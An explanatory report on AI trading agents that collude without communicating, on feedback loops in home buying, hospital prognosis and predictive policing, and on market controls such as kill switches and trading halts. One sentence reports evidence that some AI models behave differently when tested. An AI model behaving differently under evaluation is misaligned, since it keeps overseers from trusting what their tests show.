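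### Two traders with perfect forecasts

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends Kyle's model of an insider who trades alongside noise traders to include several informed traders and repeated rounds. Each round has a new asset, and every informed trader knows exactly what it will be worth at the end, so poor forecasting can't explain any of the results.

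Take the earlier example of a share with an average value of $50 that insiders know is worth $52, and assume that every 100,000 shares of net buying raises the price by $1. Two insiders could then share the profit in several ways:

| | Each insider buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 66,667 shares | $51.33 | $44,444 |
| They gain three quarters of a cartel's extra profit | 58,333 shares | $51.17 | $48,611 |
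| They act as a perfect cartel | 50,000 shares | $51.00 | $50,000 |

Competition brings the price closer to $52. The insiders would earn more if both bought less, but each would be tempted to cheat. An insider who bought 75,000 shares while the other bought 50,000 would earn $56,250 and cut the other's profit to $37,500. A cartel therefore needs a way to deter cheating. Regulators usually look for evidence of communication, because they believe that human traders can't easily sustain a cartel without it.

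The simulated market also contains noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. The market maker sets the price to limit both its own holdings and the gap between the price and the asset's value.

### Learning from profit alone

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a method that also appeared in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Each program keeps a table of estimated values for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's asset value and the current asset value. With 31 possible prices, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

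new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The weight on new experience, α, is 0.01 in the main experiments, and the weight on the future, ρ, is 0.95. A program begins by choosing order sizes at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. It can't communicate with its rivals, and the researchers didn't instruct it to cooperate.

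The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, usually with two programs, and continued each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. In a market with little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the programs earned about 10% more than traders would if they competed with each other. This extra profit was about three quarters of what a perfect cartel could gain (middle row of the table).

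### Punishment through the price

The programs in that market had learned to deter cheating. In the share example, an insider who buys 75,000 shares instead of 50,000 raises the price from $51.00 to $51.25. The other insider can detect this by comparing the last price with the last value. If both then compete for two rounds, each loses about $11,100 of profit, more than the $6,250 the first insider gained by cheating.

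Dou and colleagues looked for such punishment by disturbing the market after training had finished. They added an unexpected order from the noise traders that moved the price against the programs. When this order was 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount for all three sizes, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the round after that. In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for one round. It earned more than usual and the other earned less. Both programs then traded aggressively and earned less.

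The strongest evidence came from hiding the last price from the programs. They no longer learned to punish each other, and their extra profit fell to zero. Nothing else in the market or the reward changed, so the programs must have been using the last price to sustain their profits.

They learned this without reasoning about each other. While both programs choose at random, large orders earn the most, so both start by favouring them. When both always place large orders, profits fall, and so do the estimates for large orders. Occasional random choices then show that small orders earn more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Once both programs place small orders after such rounds, the price keeps moving moderately, so the same situation recurs and the estimates for small orders rise further. After a large price movement, large orders still have the highest estimates, so the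 programs go back to placing them, which acts as the punishment.

This works only if traders can detect a rival's trades from the price. If noise traders typically move the price by a dollar, nobody can tell that a rival has moved it by 25 cents. It also requires many investors who ignore news. With few of them, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value, as in Kyle's model. In that model, an insider trades half as much when noise trading halves, so informed orders never stand out, however little noise trading there is.

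### A mistake that raises profits

The programs also earned more than competing traders in noisy markets, but this time because they stopped placing large orders after chance losses. Suppose a program places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same round. The price jumps above the asset's value, and the program loses money. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate.

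Good luck has only a temporary effect. If the noise traders happen to sell, the program makes an unusually large profit and overestimates the value of large orders. Because it then keeps placing them, later results correct the estimate. Bad luck costs more on large orders, so the programs gradually abandon them.

When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively in a noisy market, it earned more and the other earned less, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards. The first went back to small orders even though larger ones would have earned it more. Each program was making a mistake and benefiting from the other's. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

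As noise trading increases, the extra profit first shrinks because the price becomes a worse signal, then grows again as the learning bias gets stronger. Limiting the programs' memory could therefore prevent punishment when there is little noise trading, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs could have more learning bias.

### The cost to other investors

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative, because the programs hold back orders that would have moved the price towards the asset's value. In the share example, when the programs gain three quarters of a cartel's extra profit, the price is 83 cents from the true value, compared with 67 cents under competition. Dou and colleagues also found that liquidity fell as collusion increased.

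In the quiet market, each program earned about 54 units a round on average, almost all of it from the investors who ignore news. Most of this profit came from being better informed, since competing traders would have earned about 49 units each. In a noisy market, the programs again earned about 54 units each, while the investors who ignore news lost 88 units and the noise traders lost 20.

The effect weakened as the number of programs rose from two to nine. Extra profits generally fell and prices became more informative. These results are therefore more concerning for a market with a few dominant trading firms than for one with hundreds of equal competitors.

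### Would it happen in a real market?

Some of the criticism is about the word "collusion". In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how traders can have a secret agreement if, as the researchers write, they have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest in the noisy market, where neither program responds to the other. It is weaker in the quiet market, where the programs punish deviations as a human cartel might. Whether or not this is collusion, the programs earn more and prices are less accurate.

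Training time is a more serious problem. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second, that is about 3.5 to 8,500 years of US trading hours. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, as hedge funds often do. But two firms that train separately don't know how each other's programs will behave, and a program that learned to punish one kind of rival may react badly to another.

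The programs are also much simpler than those a large firm could build. That may not make the results less worrying, because collusion through punishment grew stronger when the programs were given longer histories of prices and orders. The learning bias should be easier to remove. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues found that it grew when programs put more weight on recent experience, so giving recent experience less weight would reduce it.

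Such a program could make money by trading aggressively against its rivals. But when the researchers let the programs choose their own learning settings, the programs sometimes all settled on less accurate ones, even though any one of them could have gained by switching. A firm's engineers would have a strong reason to switch.

The most important simplification may be that opponents are stable. In the main experiments, all the programs use the same learning method with the same settings, and the distribution of asset values never changes. In slides with the same title as the study, Yang (2025) describes the study's subject as behaviour "once learning has stabilized". In a real market, firms replace their programs, new competitors arrive, and profitable signals fade, so learning may never stabilise.

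Researchers can't yet tell from market data whether trading algorithms collude because, as Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, they don't know which traders use which algorithms. The experiments show that collusion can arise without anyone designing it, but not that it has happened on any exchange.

### Traders that plan ahead

The programs in those experiments simply repeat what has worked in similar situations. In a later study, the same researchers gave programs the ability to plan, which means predicting how an order placed now will affect the situations they face later. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a simulated market with three groups:

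- **Informed speculators.** There are only a few of them, so each has a noticeable influence on the price.
- **Positive-feedback investors.** They buy when prices have been rising and sell when prices have been falling.
- **Arbitrageurs.** They trade against mistaken prices, but limits on their trading prevent them from correcting every mistake.

A trader who buys shares and then sells them normally loses money through price impact. But if the price rise attracts enough positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices are rising, the trader can profit by selling to them at the higher prices their buying has helped create.

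Coordinating such trades is harder than holding back orders. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so a joint plan tends to collapse just when it should become profitable. If the price never rises that far, the speculators have less profit to lose, so the threat of punishment is weak.

The planning programs nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more complex form of punishment through the price. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they bought together, pushing the price above the asset's value, and later sold together. They also learned the reverse pattern, in which the price falls too far. Goldstein shows that after good news raises an asset's value, the price overshoots the new value and then returns to it when planning programs trade, but not when competing traders or the simpler programs do.

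Rewarding the programs for profit was enough for training to select orders for their effect on other investors, which is agent-like behaviour. The coin and bank examples show only that an incentive to influence outcomes exists, but the programs in this study found and exploited one. The ability to plan also seems to matter, since simpler programs with the same kind of reward didn't learn to do this.

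Whether planning programs could do the same in a real market depends on how many investors chase prices and how much money arbitrageurs can bet against them. An arbitrageur with enough money could profit by selling as soon as the price rose too far, which would end the rise early. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) therefore presents the finding as something AI speculators could do.

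### Language models as traders

A Q-learning program starts with almost no knowledge and develops its strategy over millions of rewarded rounds, whereas a language model already has tendencies learned from text, and its owner tells it in ordinary language how to trade. Lopez-Lira notes in *Can Large Language Models Trade* that trading by language models has no clear rules or objective function. A language model told to maximise profit may never have been trained on the profits of its own trades, so evidence about Q-learning programs doesn't automatically apply to it.

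Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated auction that collects orders and fills them at a single price. Like human investors in earlier studies, the agents tended to sell assets that had gained value while keeping those that had lost it, and they expected recent price movements to continue. As in 1988 experiments with human traders, the excess of buy orders over sell orders predicted prices, and trading volume was higher when the agents disagreed more.

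The researchers scored the agents' written reasoning for signs of 20 mechanisms that might explain their behaviour. They then changed the agents' instructions to strengthen or weaken particular mechanisms, which significantly changed the size of price bubbles. This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the written reasoning alone, because that reasoning may not be what produced the agents' orders.

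The result suggests that a few sentences of instructions could affect a market's stability if enough agents received them. If agents that expect price rises to continue behave like positive-feedback investors, programs like those in the planning study could exploit them. This is still a conjecture, because the two studies tested the two kinds of system in separate markets.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether language-model agents would buy and sell together. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments. The researchers will compare them, under the same controlled conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules.

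In June 2026, BIS announced a project to study how language-model agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. BIS also plans to find out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether stress and uncertainty amplify this similarity, and which interventions change it. The work was still to be done when BIS announced it, so BIS did not yet have evidence about which design choices cause herding.

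Kohli found that shared risk rules mattered more than the number of AI suppliers, though the agents were not language models. Project Logos could follow up by giving language models the same loss and seeing whether they all sell.

To identify the cause, the researchers would have to change one feature at a time, such as the underlying model, the instructions, the news each agent receives or its loss limit. Using more suppliers would do little to prevent a crash if agents with the same loss limit sold together even when they were built on different models, but the choice of supplier would matter much more if agents sold together only when they used the same model.

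Even a clear result would depend on assumptions about how much money the agents manage and how orders move prices. The agents might also behave differently outside the simulation. Goldstein argues that experiments with AI traders should apply well to real markets because the programs, unlike people, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is plausible for a Q-learning program, which receives only a few numbers, but less so for a language model. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, pointed to evidence in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that some AI models behave differently in tests.

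Even if a program has no information that it is being tested, the real market may still differ from the simulated one. A Q-learning program that has learned to punish a single identical rival can't rely on the same strategy against dozens of different ones. Goldstein and colleagues are now studying markets that contain both humans and AI. They assume that people have information the programs lack and that the programs are better at learning from prices.

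### Trading with real money

Some people already trust language models with real money. Lopez-Lira mentions strategies based on them that manage 50 million in assets, but that figure doesn't show how well the strategies perform or whether their orders move prices. The founders' accounts of large profits on Kalshi and the stock market don't settle these questions either.

A rough calculation shows when price impact would matter. Suppose a $50 million fund divides its money equally among 20 companies and sells one holding, worth $2.5 million, in a day. If the company's shares have a daily volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule, with a constant of 1, gives a price impact of 2% × √0.0025, or 0.1%. If the daily volume is only $10 million, the impact is 1%.

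The same fund could therefore trade shares in the largest companies with little effect on their prices, but noticeably move the prices of small ones. A trial with a few thousand dollars in large companies could show whether a language model picks good investments, but it would show almost nothing about how the model behaves when its own orders move the price. To learn that, the owner would need to place larger orders, randomise some of them, and record them all.

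### What trading firms use now

Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden cited a Financial Markets Standards Board review that gives practitioners' views of how AI is used in markets. Such a review can describe common practice, but it does not count the orders AI systems place.

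Other forms of AI are already used more directly in trading. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, that major digital platforms have begun to offer trading bots based on it, and that hedge funds train execution programs with it. These examples don't necessarily contradict Breeden, because executing a trade that someone else has chosen is a much narrower task than deciding what to buy.

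Crowding can occur even when AI is used only for research and people authorise every trade. A manager who approves a recommendation may have no way of knowing that dozens of other managers have just approved the same one.

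## Acting forecasts in housing, hospitals and policing

A trading firm usually finds out within minutes or days what happened after it acted. Other organisations wait months, and some never learn whether a forecast was right, because acting on it removed the evidence. Zillow, a US property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars buying homes at prices set partly by an algorithm. Researchers have modelled how hospitals and police departments could act on harmful forecasts for years while their records appeared to confirm the forecasts.

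### Zillow Offers

Zillow's pricing model, the Zestimate, estimates the value of more than 100 million US homes. Through Zillow Offers, the company also bought, renovated and resold homes, so it had to predict what each one would sell for months later. In February 2021, it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas. Investors who sued Zillow allege that this removed a pricing expert from the process, according to the court order *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022).

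A later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), summarises further allegations by the investors. They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but had fallen behind its competitors, so it started "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Neither order establishes that the investors' claims are true.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service. It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for its homes than it now expected to sell them for. The division lost $422 million before tax in the quarter and, as Zillow Group later reported, $881 million over the year.

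### Why Zillow overpaid

On a call with investors, Zillow Group said its margin had swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5–7%. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. But random errors on thousands of homes should largely cancel out. To lose money on the average home, Zillow must have misjudged the whole market, bought mainly the homes it had overvalued, or deliberately offered too much.

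Homeowners could have caused the second problem. They know about damp basements and noisy neighbours that a model can't detect, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 50% of owners accept the high offers and 10% accept the low ones, Zillow overpays for five out of every six homes it buys. It overpays by an average of about $13,300 per home, even though the errors in its offers cancel out. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) suggests this effect, called adverse selection, as one possible reason for the failure. Testing the model on all home sales would not reveal this effect.

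The alleged increases of up to 7% could also explain much of the loss. According to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. A 7% increase on that price is $28,000, close to the $31,000 reduction in value. But the investors allege increases of at most 7%, so the average was presumably smaller. If the allegation is true, part of the fault lay in the decision rule rather than the forecast.

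Zillow's own buying might have distorted its estimates, because valuation models rely on recent sales nearby. The direct effect was probably small. If Zillow bought one in ten of the homes sold in an area and overpaid by 7% for each, the average recorded price would rise by only 0.7%. Other sellers might then have asked for more, but Zillow's published results don't measure such reactions. RISMedia (2022) reported that by February 2022 Zillow had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of its homes, faster and at better prices than it had projected. If Zillow's purchases had been keeping prices high, its rapid sales should have lowered them, although a strong national market could have hidden the fall.

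*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports on Bank of America's review of more than 300 of the homes. Heavy overpaying in particular cities suggests that Zillow made local mistakes as well as misjudging the national market. But *One Year Later* (2022) reports that Opendoor, a competitor that kept buying, had to write down its homes by a similar amount per home a year later, so Zillow's management wasn't the only possible cause of such losses. The case looks more like a forecasting failure, made worse by how Zillow chose and priced its purchases, than a runaway feedback loop.

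### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Zillow could tell from its losses that something was wrong, but a hospital may get no such warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients radiotherapy was helping.

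Hospitals often judge such models by a measure called AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

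| | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of the proportion of survivors who had the better forecast and the proportion of patients who died who had the worse one. Before the change, both are 60%. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had the better forecast, and 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%) had the worse one. The AUC therefore rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, even though twenty more patients died within six months.

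A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But researchers check calibration much less often than AUC, and if the hospital did find the error, it might respond by retraining the model. The new model would predict 20% survival, and 20% would survive. The forecasts would then stay perfectly calibrated while patients continued to die unnecessarily.

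Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it can't have improved treatment. Either the hospital treats patients as it did before, or the changes in treatment don't affect outcomes. A good model should therefore sometimes appear to get worse. If doctors use a model to find patients at high risk of a heart attack and prevent the attacks, its AUC falls, and a hospital that looked only at AUC might abandon a model that was saving lives.

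These results depend on the assumptions that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The numerical experiments used simulated data, so they don't show how common the problem is. In some of them, a harmful policy raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effect was not unusually strong.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, add an example in which a harmful rule also prevents a hospital from noticing medical progress. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO, these patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves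 enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses it on these patients.

Both groups of researchers recommend models that make conditional forecasts, one for each treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. The hospital could then see whom to treat. Training such a model requires data from randomised trials, or records that include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. To test whether a model helps, researchers can give it to some randomly chosen hospitals or teams and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. But such a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

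### Evidence from patients in a coma

The best evidence from real patients concerns doctors' own forecasts after cardiac arrest. When doctors expect that a patient in a coma will never recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies whether or not the forecast was right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how this prevents doctors from learning from their errors.

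In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review the deaths of 1,431 patients at one US centre. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and the other 564 had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

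In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. All the experts who reviewed a case agreed on at least 1% in 227 cases, and on at least 10% in only 18. Many of the deaths involved some uncertainty, but every reviewer gave the patient a substantial chance in only a few. These estimates are opinions about something nobody can now observe.

A German study avoided part of this problem by following 101 patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, found that 33 of them had a good outcome a year later. Doctors had tested the reflexes of 29 of those 33 in the first week, and five had lacked both pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor outcome. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because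 of that sign alone, all five would probably have died, and the forecasts would have appeared correct in the records.

Combining tests worked much better. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome, which suggests that many pessimistic forecasts would be right even if treatment continued. But the sample is small. If the combined tests wrongly predicted a bad outcome for 9% of patients who could recover, there would be about a 1-in-22 chance of seeing no wrong predictions in a study of 33 such patients.

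### Patrols that confirm their own forecast

Police data can mislead in a similar way, because officers discover crimes only where they go. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent the forecast as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

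Suppose the urn contains nine red balls and one black ball, and the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either neighbourhood. The red neighbourhood gets 90% of the visits and so produces about 90% of the discoveries. The new data match the forecast, and nothing moves the patrols back towards an equal split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, even though the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

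If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them, but a rough calculation suggests that, starting with ten balls of each colour, it would typically need about 37 years of daily patrols to reach even 60%. Over shorter periods, luck in the first few discoveries matters more than the difference in crime.

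Patrols shift faster when the gap is wider and police find more crimes. A simulation of two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% within 1,000 simulated days. The simulation also gradually dropped old incidents from the data, which speeds up the shift.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they also come from places without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the researchers' formula sends 59.9% of patrols to the first neighbourhood, only about three percentage points too many. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that residents seldom report.

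The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more often. If the red neighbourhood gets 90% of patrols, police leave 90% of the crimes they discover there out of the data, and 10% of those they discover in the other neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood then adds data at 9% of its crime rate, so the urn can converge on the true ratio of the two crime rates. The correction changes only the data, so police can apply it to commercial software without knowing how the software works. But it discards most of the discoveries when patrols are very uneven, and it can't help in a neighbourhood that police never visit.

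Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The predictions varied widely from run to run with ordinary data. The correction kept them near the right split, although they were still noisy.

This evidence comes entirely from simulations, so it doesn't show how often such a loop occurs in real police departments. In the urn model, patrols never deter crime, and both discoveries and reports reflect the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven, in which case their correction may fail. A department could test for the loop by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places and comparing what they find with the forecast.

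### Comparison with trading

Trading firms and home-buying companies lose their own money when their forecasts are wrong, which gives them a reason to stop. Zillow paused its purchases before it announced that it would close its home-buying business. When a hospital or police department acts on a harmful forecast, the people hurt are mostly patients or residents, who may not know that the forecast exists.

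| | Trading | Home buying | Hospital treatment | Police patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Less than a second to days | Months | Hours to years | Days for new data, often years for a large shift |
| Visibility of error | Losses appear quickly, but their cause may be unclear | Losses appear when homes sell or lose value | Often hidden, because nobody sees what treatment would have done | Hidden where police don't go, unless residents report crimes |
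| Reversibility | The firm can close positions, often at a loss | The company can resell homes, often at a loss | Doctors can change the policy but can't reverse a death | Police can move patrols the next day but can't easily undo arrests |
| Who can call a halt | The firm, its broker or the exchange | The company | The hospital or the treating doctors | The police department or the city |

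## Limits, halts and oversight

A trading firm can refuse to release a program, its broker can block an order, and an exchange can stop trading altogether. Each control interrupts the loop between forecast and outcome at a different point:

| Control | When it acts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before a firm releases or changes a program | The trading firm |
| Pre-trade limit | When an order exceeds a set price, size or rate | The firm or its broker, often with further limits at the exchange |
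| Kill switch | When a person or a monitoring program decides that a system is misbehaving | The firm, its broker or the exchange |
| Halt in one security | When its price moves too far from its recent level | The exchange that lists it |
| Market-wide halt | When a share index falls by a set percentage in a day | All the exchanges, under a common rule |
| Records | All the time, for investigators to use later | Firms, exchanges and regulators |

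The EU puts the controls on firms into one set of standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. US regulators spread similar requirements across several rules.

### Testing before release

Under RTS 6, a firm must test a trading program away from the live market and check that it communicates correctly with each exchange. The firm's systems must also cope with twice the heaviest load of the previous six months. The firm then releases the program with preset limits on its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses.

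The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade their own money followed the UK version. The best-prepared firms tested their programs on stressful periods of past trading and added new periods soon after they occurred. Others tried only a narrow range of conditions or had no written testing policy. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests, and some didn't understand how the supplier had developed the product. The review doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness. The FCA later disclosed, in reply to an information request, that it had required two of the firms to attest to their progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

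Even a good test on past data can't show how a program would affect the market, because old prices don't respond to new orders. If a firm replays the May 2010 crash, prices fall and recover the same way whatever the program does, so the firm can learn whether the program would have survived the crash but not whether it would have made the crash worse. A simulated market with traders who react can help answer the second question, but the result depends on how the firm models those traders.

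Many firms in the FCA's review also sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely. Pilots are good at catching mistakes in how a firm has connected its systems. They are much worse at revealing feedback, since by the square-root rule an order a hundredth of the size has a tenth of the price impact. They can also miss rare faults. A 100-day pilot has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears on one trading day in a thousand.

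### Pre-trade limits

In the United States, the main rule on limits is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Some customers had been sending orders through a broker's connection without any check by the broker. The rule requires a broker to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also block orders with an abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, it must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule.

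RTS 6 requires similar limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle on repeated trades, which might have stopped Knight's router. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the system must switch it off until an authorised person switches it back on.

The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them at the firm's own gateway, which blocked any order that broke a limit before it left the firm. Firms were weaker at managing the controls. Some hadn't recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Good management matters because a limit only works if it is set at the right level. Citigroup had working limits in 2022, but had set several of them too high to stop the trade.

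ESMA, the authority that coordinates the EU's national market regulators, has since issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It did so because national regulators had been supervising pre-trade controls in different ways, as ESMA (2026) acknowledged in its announcement. The briefing draws on a 2024 joint review of these controls, which Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* links to the Nordic crash that Citigroup's order set off. The briefing includes guidance on hard and soft blocks. It isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

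### Kill switches

RTS 6 also requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange. An early draft, *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), explains that a firm may need to withdraw only some of its orders, so it must know where each one came from. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts that reach staff within five seconds. Even that can be slow, since Knight's router made about 7,500 trades in five seconds.

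A kill switch cancels open orders but can't undo completed trades. If a firm has bought shares and is halfway through selling futures to protect itself, switching the program off leaves half the position unprotected. Staff who know this may hesitate to use the switch. They may also be unsure whether the program is at fault or the market is just moving, so written instructions on when to disconnect are useful.

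A switch that protects one firm can also hurt the others. If twenty market makers have switches that trip at similar losses, they may all stop offering to buy within seconds of each other, when sellers need them most. No rule on individual firms prevents this, because each firm is doing what its regulator asked.

### Halts for one share and for the whole market

Exchanges can pause trading for everybody. In the United States, a scheme called limit up-limit down sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% on either side for most large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the average is $50, a large company's shares can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If sellers are still offering shares at $47.50 after 15 seconds and nobody has bought them, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The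 scheme began in April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019.

The band moves with the share's five-minute average price, so a sudden fall triggers a pause but a steady one does not. A share that falls by 1% a minute stays roughly 2.5% below that average, so it could lose about 18% in 20 minutes without a pause.

Market-wide halts cover some of this gap because they depend on the fall from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 falls by 7%, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. These rules halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index finished those days 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% below the previous close, and it never reached the 13% threshold.

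In the UK, exchanges follow a separate standard, RTS 7. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports that the FCA proposes to move the provisions of RTS 7 into its handbook and add guidance on what exchanges should do during an outage.

### 24 August 2015

Limit up-limit down had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff described the day in a research note that December. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below its previous close and was 7.8% below it by 9:35 a.m. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 securities, 327 of which were exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's.

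Market makers price such a fund by adding up the value of the shares it holds, and they hedge by trading those shares. That morning, many of the shares had not yet opened or were paused. Market makers who couldn't value or hedge a fund bid less for it or didn't bid, so its price fell further and caused more pauses. Another fund that tracked the same index as the largest fund fell by 26%, though the two held almost identical shares.

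The bands also hindered the recovery. After a fund had traded at an absurdly low price, that price helped to set the next band, so a rebound towards a sensible level could trigger another pause. The market-wide halt never took effect, because the index fell by only about 5.3%. The index understated how far the market had fallen because it used old prices for companies whose shares hadn't opened.

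Pauses in some securities made others harder to price, which supports the criticism of halts. But market makers were already withdrawing in the opening minutes, and it isn't possible to tell from the data what would have happened without pauses. The bands prevented trades like those of May 2010, when Accenture's shares sold for one cent. Exchanges later kept the scheme but fixed particular faults by changing how they reopen paused securities and set the first band of the day.

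### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Halts may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. An investor who must sell today and expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Because investors act on this forecast, it can be self-fulfilling.

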